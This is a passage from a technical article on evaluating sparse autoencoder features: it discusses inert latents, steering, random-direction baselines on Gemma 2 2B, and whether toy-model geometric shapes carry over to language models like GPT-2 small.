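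The inert latents could still steer the output. Bal forced a latent to a fixed value on inputs without its matched feature, then divided the rise in the toy model's output for that feature by the average change in the other outputs. This ratio was 310 for feature 8 and latent 78, and between 143 and 261 for the other four inert matches. Setting latent 78 to zero on inputs with feature 8 had no effect, because it was already zero.

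Steering works because it bypasses the encoder. Forcing latent 78 to a negative value adds a negative multiple of w_1 to the activation, which is almost the same as adding a positive multiple of w_8. The toy model then reads out feature 8. The encoder cannot produce that negative value, so the test confirms that the line is right but gives no evidence that the latent detects feature 8. Latents meant for monitoring therefore need to be tested on when they are active, and those meant for steering on their effect.

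### A small check on GPT-2

Bal also ran the audit on a published SAE for one layer of GPT-2 small, using 83 concepts such as astronomy, law and beekeeping. Nobody knows the true directions for these concepts, so Bal estimated each one as the average activation on eight prompts about the concept minus the average on eight other prompts. Because these estimates are rough, Bal used a threshold of only 0.5.

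Seven concepts passed, and one of the seven matches was inert. With so few matches, the 95 percent confidence interval for the inert share runs from about 0.4 to 58 percent. A silent latent is also weaker evidence here than in the toy model, because the estimated direction may be wrong. One latent was the nearest match for eight unrelated concepts, with positive and negative cosines whose absolute values ranged from 0.30 to 0.70. It might combine several features or respond to something the prompts have in common, but Bal does not resolve this.

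### Checks when W is unknown

In a real network, the evidence has to come from indirect checks.

Checking that a direction recurs across seeds and subsamples helps rule out directions that depend on one training run. But stable directions can still be wrong. In the earlier four-feature experiment, the SAEs returned the same wrong pair sums almost every time. Runs can also agree because they share a starting point. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Brzozowski and Chung that traced the reported stability of archetypal SAEs to their identical initialisation. When the runs were initialised independently, the archetypal constraint gave no advantage.

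Unstable directions can still contain real information. In another study that Shi and colleagues review, latents that differed between runs lay in subspaces that recurred. Rotated crosses, which an SAE without a sparsity penalty can learn from two antipodal pairs, are an example. Comparing subspaces as well as single directions distinguishes this case from noise.

Accurate reconstruction of held-out activations shows that a dictionary has not merely memorised its training sample, but it cannot establish which directions are real features, as the SAE with k = 13 shows. Reconstruction also gives most weight to directions with high variance, whether or not the network uses them. Shi and colleagues report that, in one network, an SAE used 593 latents for the direction with the highest variance, although altering that direction had no effect on the output after the first position in the text.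 An SAE trained to preserve the network's output used only two latents for that direction.

Intervention tests whether a direction affects the output, which the other checks do not. But a sum of features also affects the output. In a toy model, adding w_1 + w_2 to the activation raises the outputs for both features, and we can see that there are two because we know W. In a language model, steering along a direction labelled "blue square" will produce more blue squares whether the network stores one feature for blue squares or separate features for blue and square. The tests for sums of features are therefore still needed after a successful intervention.

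A convincing description of what a direction represents is weak evidence by itself that the direction is a real feature. In a 2021 study of the language model BERT by Bolukbasi and others (also reviewed by Shi and colleagues), people looked at the sentences that scored highest along a direction. They found a pattern in 80 percent of cases for the network's own coordinates and 82 percent for random directions, but in only 14 percent for random sets of sentences.

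Models trained on board games offer a partial substitute for W, because the position on the board is known. Shi and colleagues report that the best SAEs for a chess model recovered board positions with a score of 0.85. SAEs trained on an untrained copy of the model scored 0.01, and linear probes, which are trained on the correct answers, scored 0.98. This is good evidence that the SAEs found something the model had learned, though only for the board properties the researchers listed.

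### Scores of nearly random directions

Korznikov and colleagues applied the comparison with random directions to real networks. They trained SAEs on activations from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. In one version, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. In another, the decoder directions stayed fixed at their random starting values. The rest of the SAE trained normally.

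The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents. The interpretability score measures how well a language model can use a short description of a latent to predict whether it is active. Probing measures how well a single latent classifies a concept. Causal editing tests whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject, such as which country a city is in, without changing others.

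| Evaluation | Fully trained | Directions kept near random start | Directions frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.88 | – |
| Probing with one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 |

Directions that stay close to their random start can therefore still score high on interpretability or causal editing. The abstract reports a closer result for probing, 0.69 against 0.72, but that result comes from the frozen version. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these evaluations are not sufficient evidence of meaningful features, and recommend training such baselines alongside any new type of SAE.

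The latents in the middle column are less random than they sound. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of about 0.6 with any feature, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in this layer's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. These latents can therefore learn to align substantially with a feature without meeting the usual threshold for recovery. A stricter limit of 0.95 still allows a cosine of about 0.3, and causal editing fell only to 0.68 under that limit.

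The frozen version is a cleaner test of random directions, although its encoder still learns. It did clearly worse than the fully trained SAEs on explained variance and causal editing but almost as well on probing. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that some of the tens of thousands of latents will match a concept by chance. In the other two layers they tested, one of them in Llama 3 8B, even the fully trained SAEs scored only slightly above 0.5 on causal editing, so we can learn little about the directions from those results. The choice of task also matters. Shi and colleagues tested whether a few latents could control how GPT-2 small resolves an indirect object, and they report that an SAE with frozen directions did much worse than trained ones.

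### How far the toy shapes carry over

The polytopes that Shi and colleagues list all come from toy models. Their examples from language models have other shapes, such as the circles in which GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week and the months. SAEs tend to cover curved structures like these with many latents that each respond to one part.

Even a clear shape may not reflect how the network computes. GPT-2 small represents the days of the week in a clean circle but answered only 8 of 49 questions about them correctly.

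Some latents in Gemma point in opposite directions, which is a reason to keep the sign of each recovered direction and to look for a second feature pointing the opposite way. However, finding four directions that resemble part of a pentagon does not justify adding a fifth.
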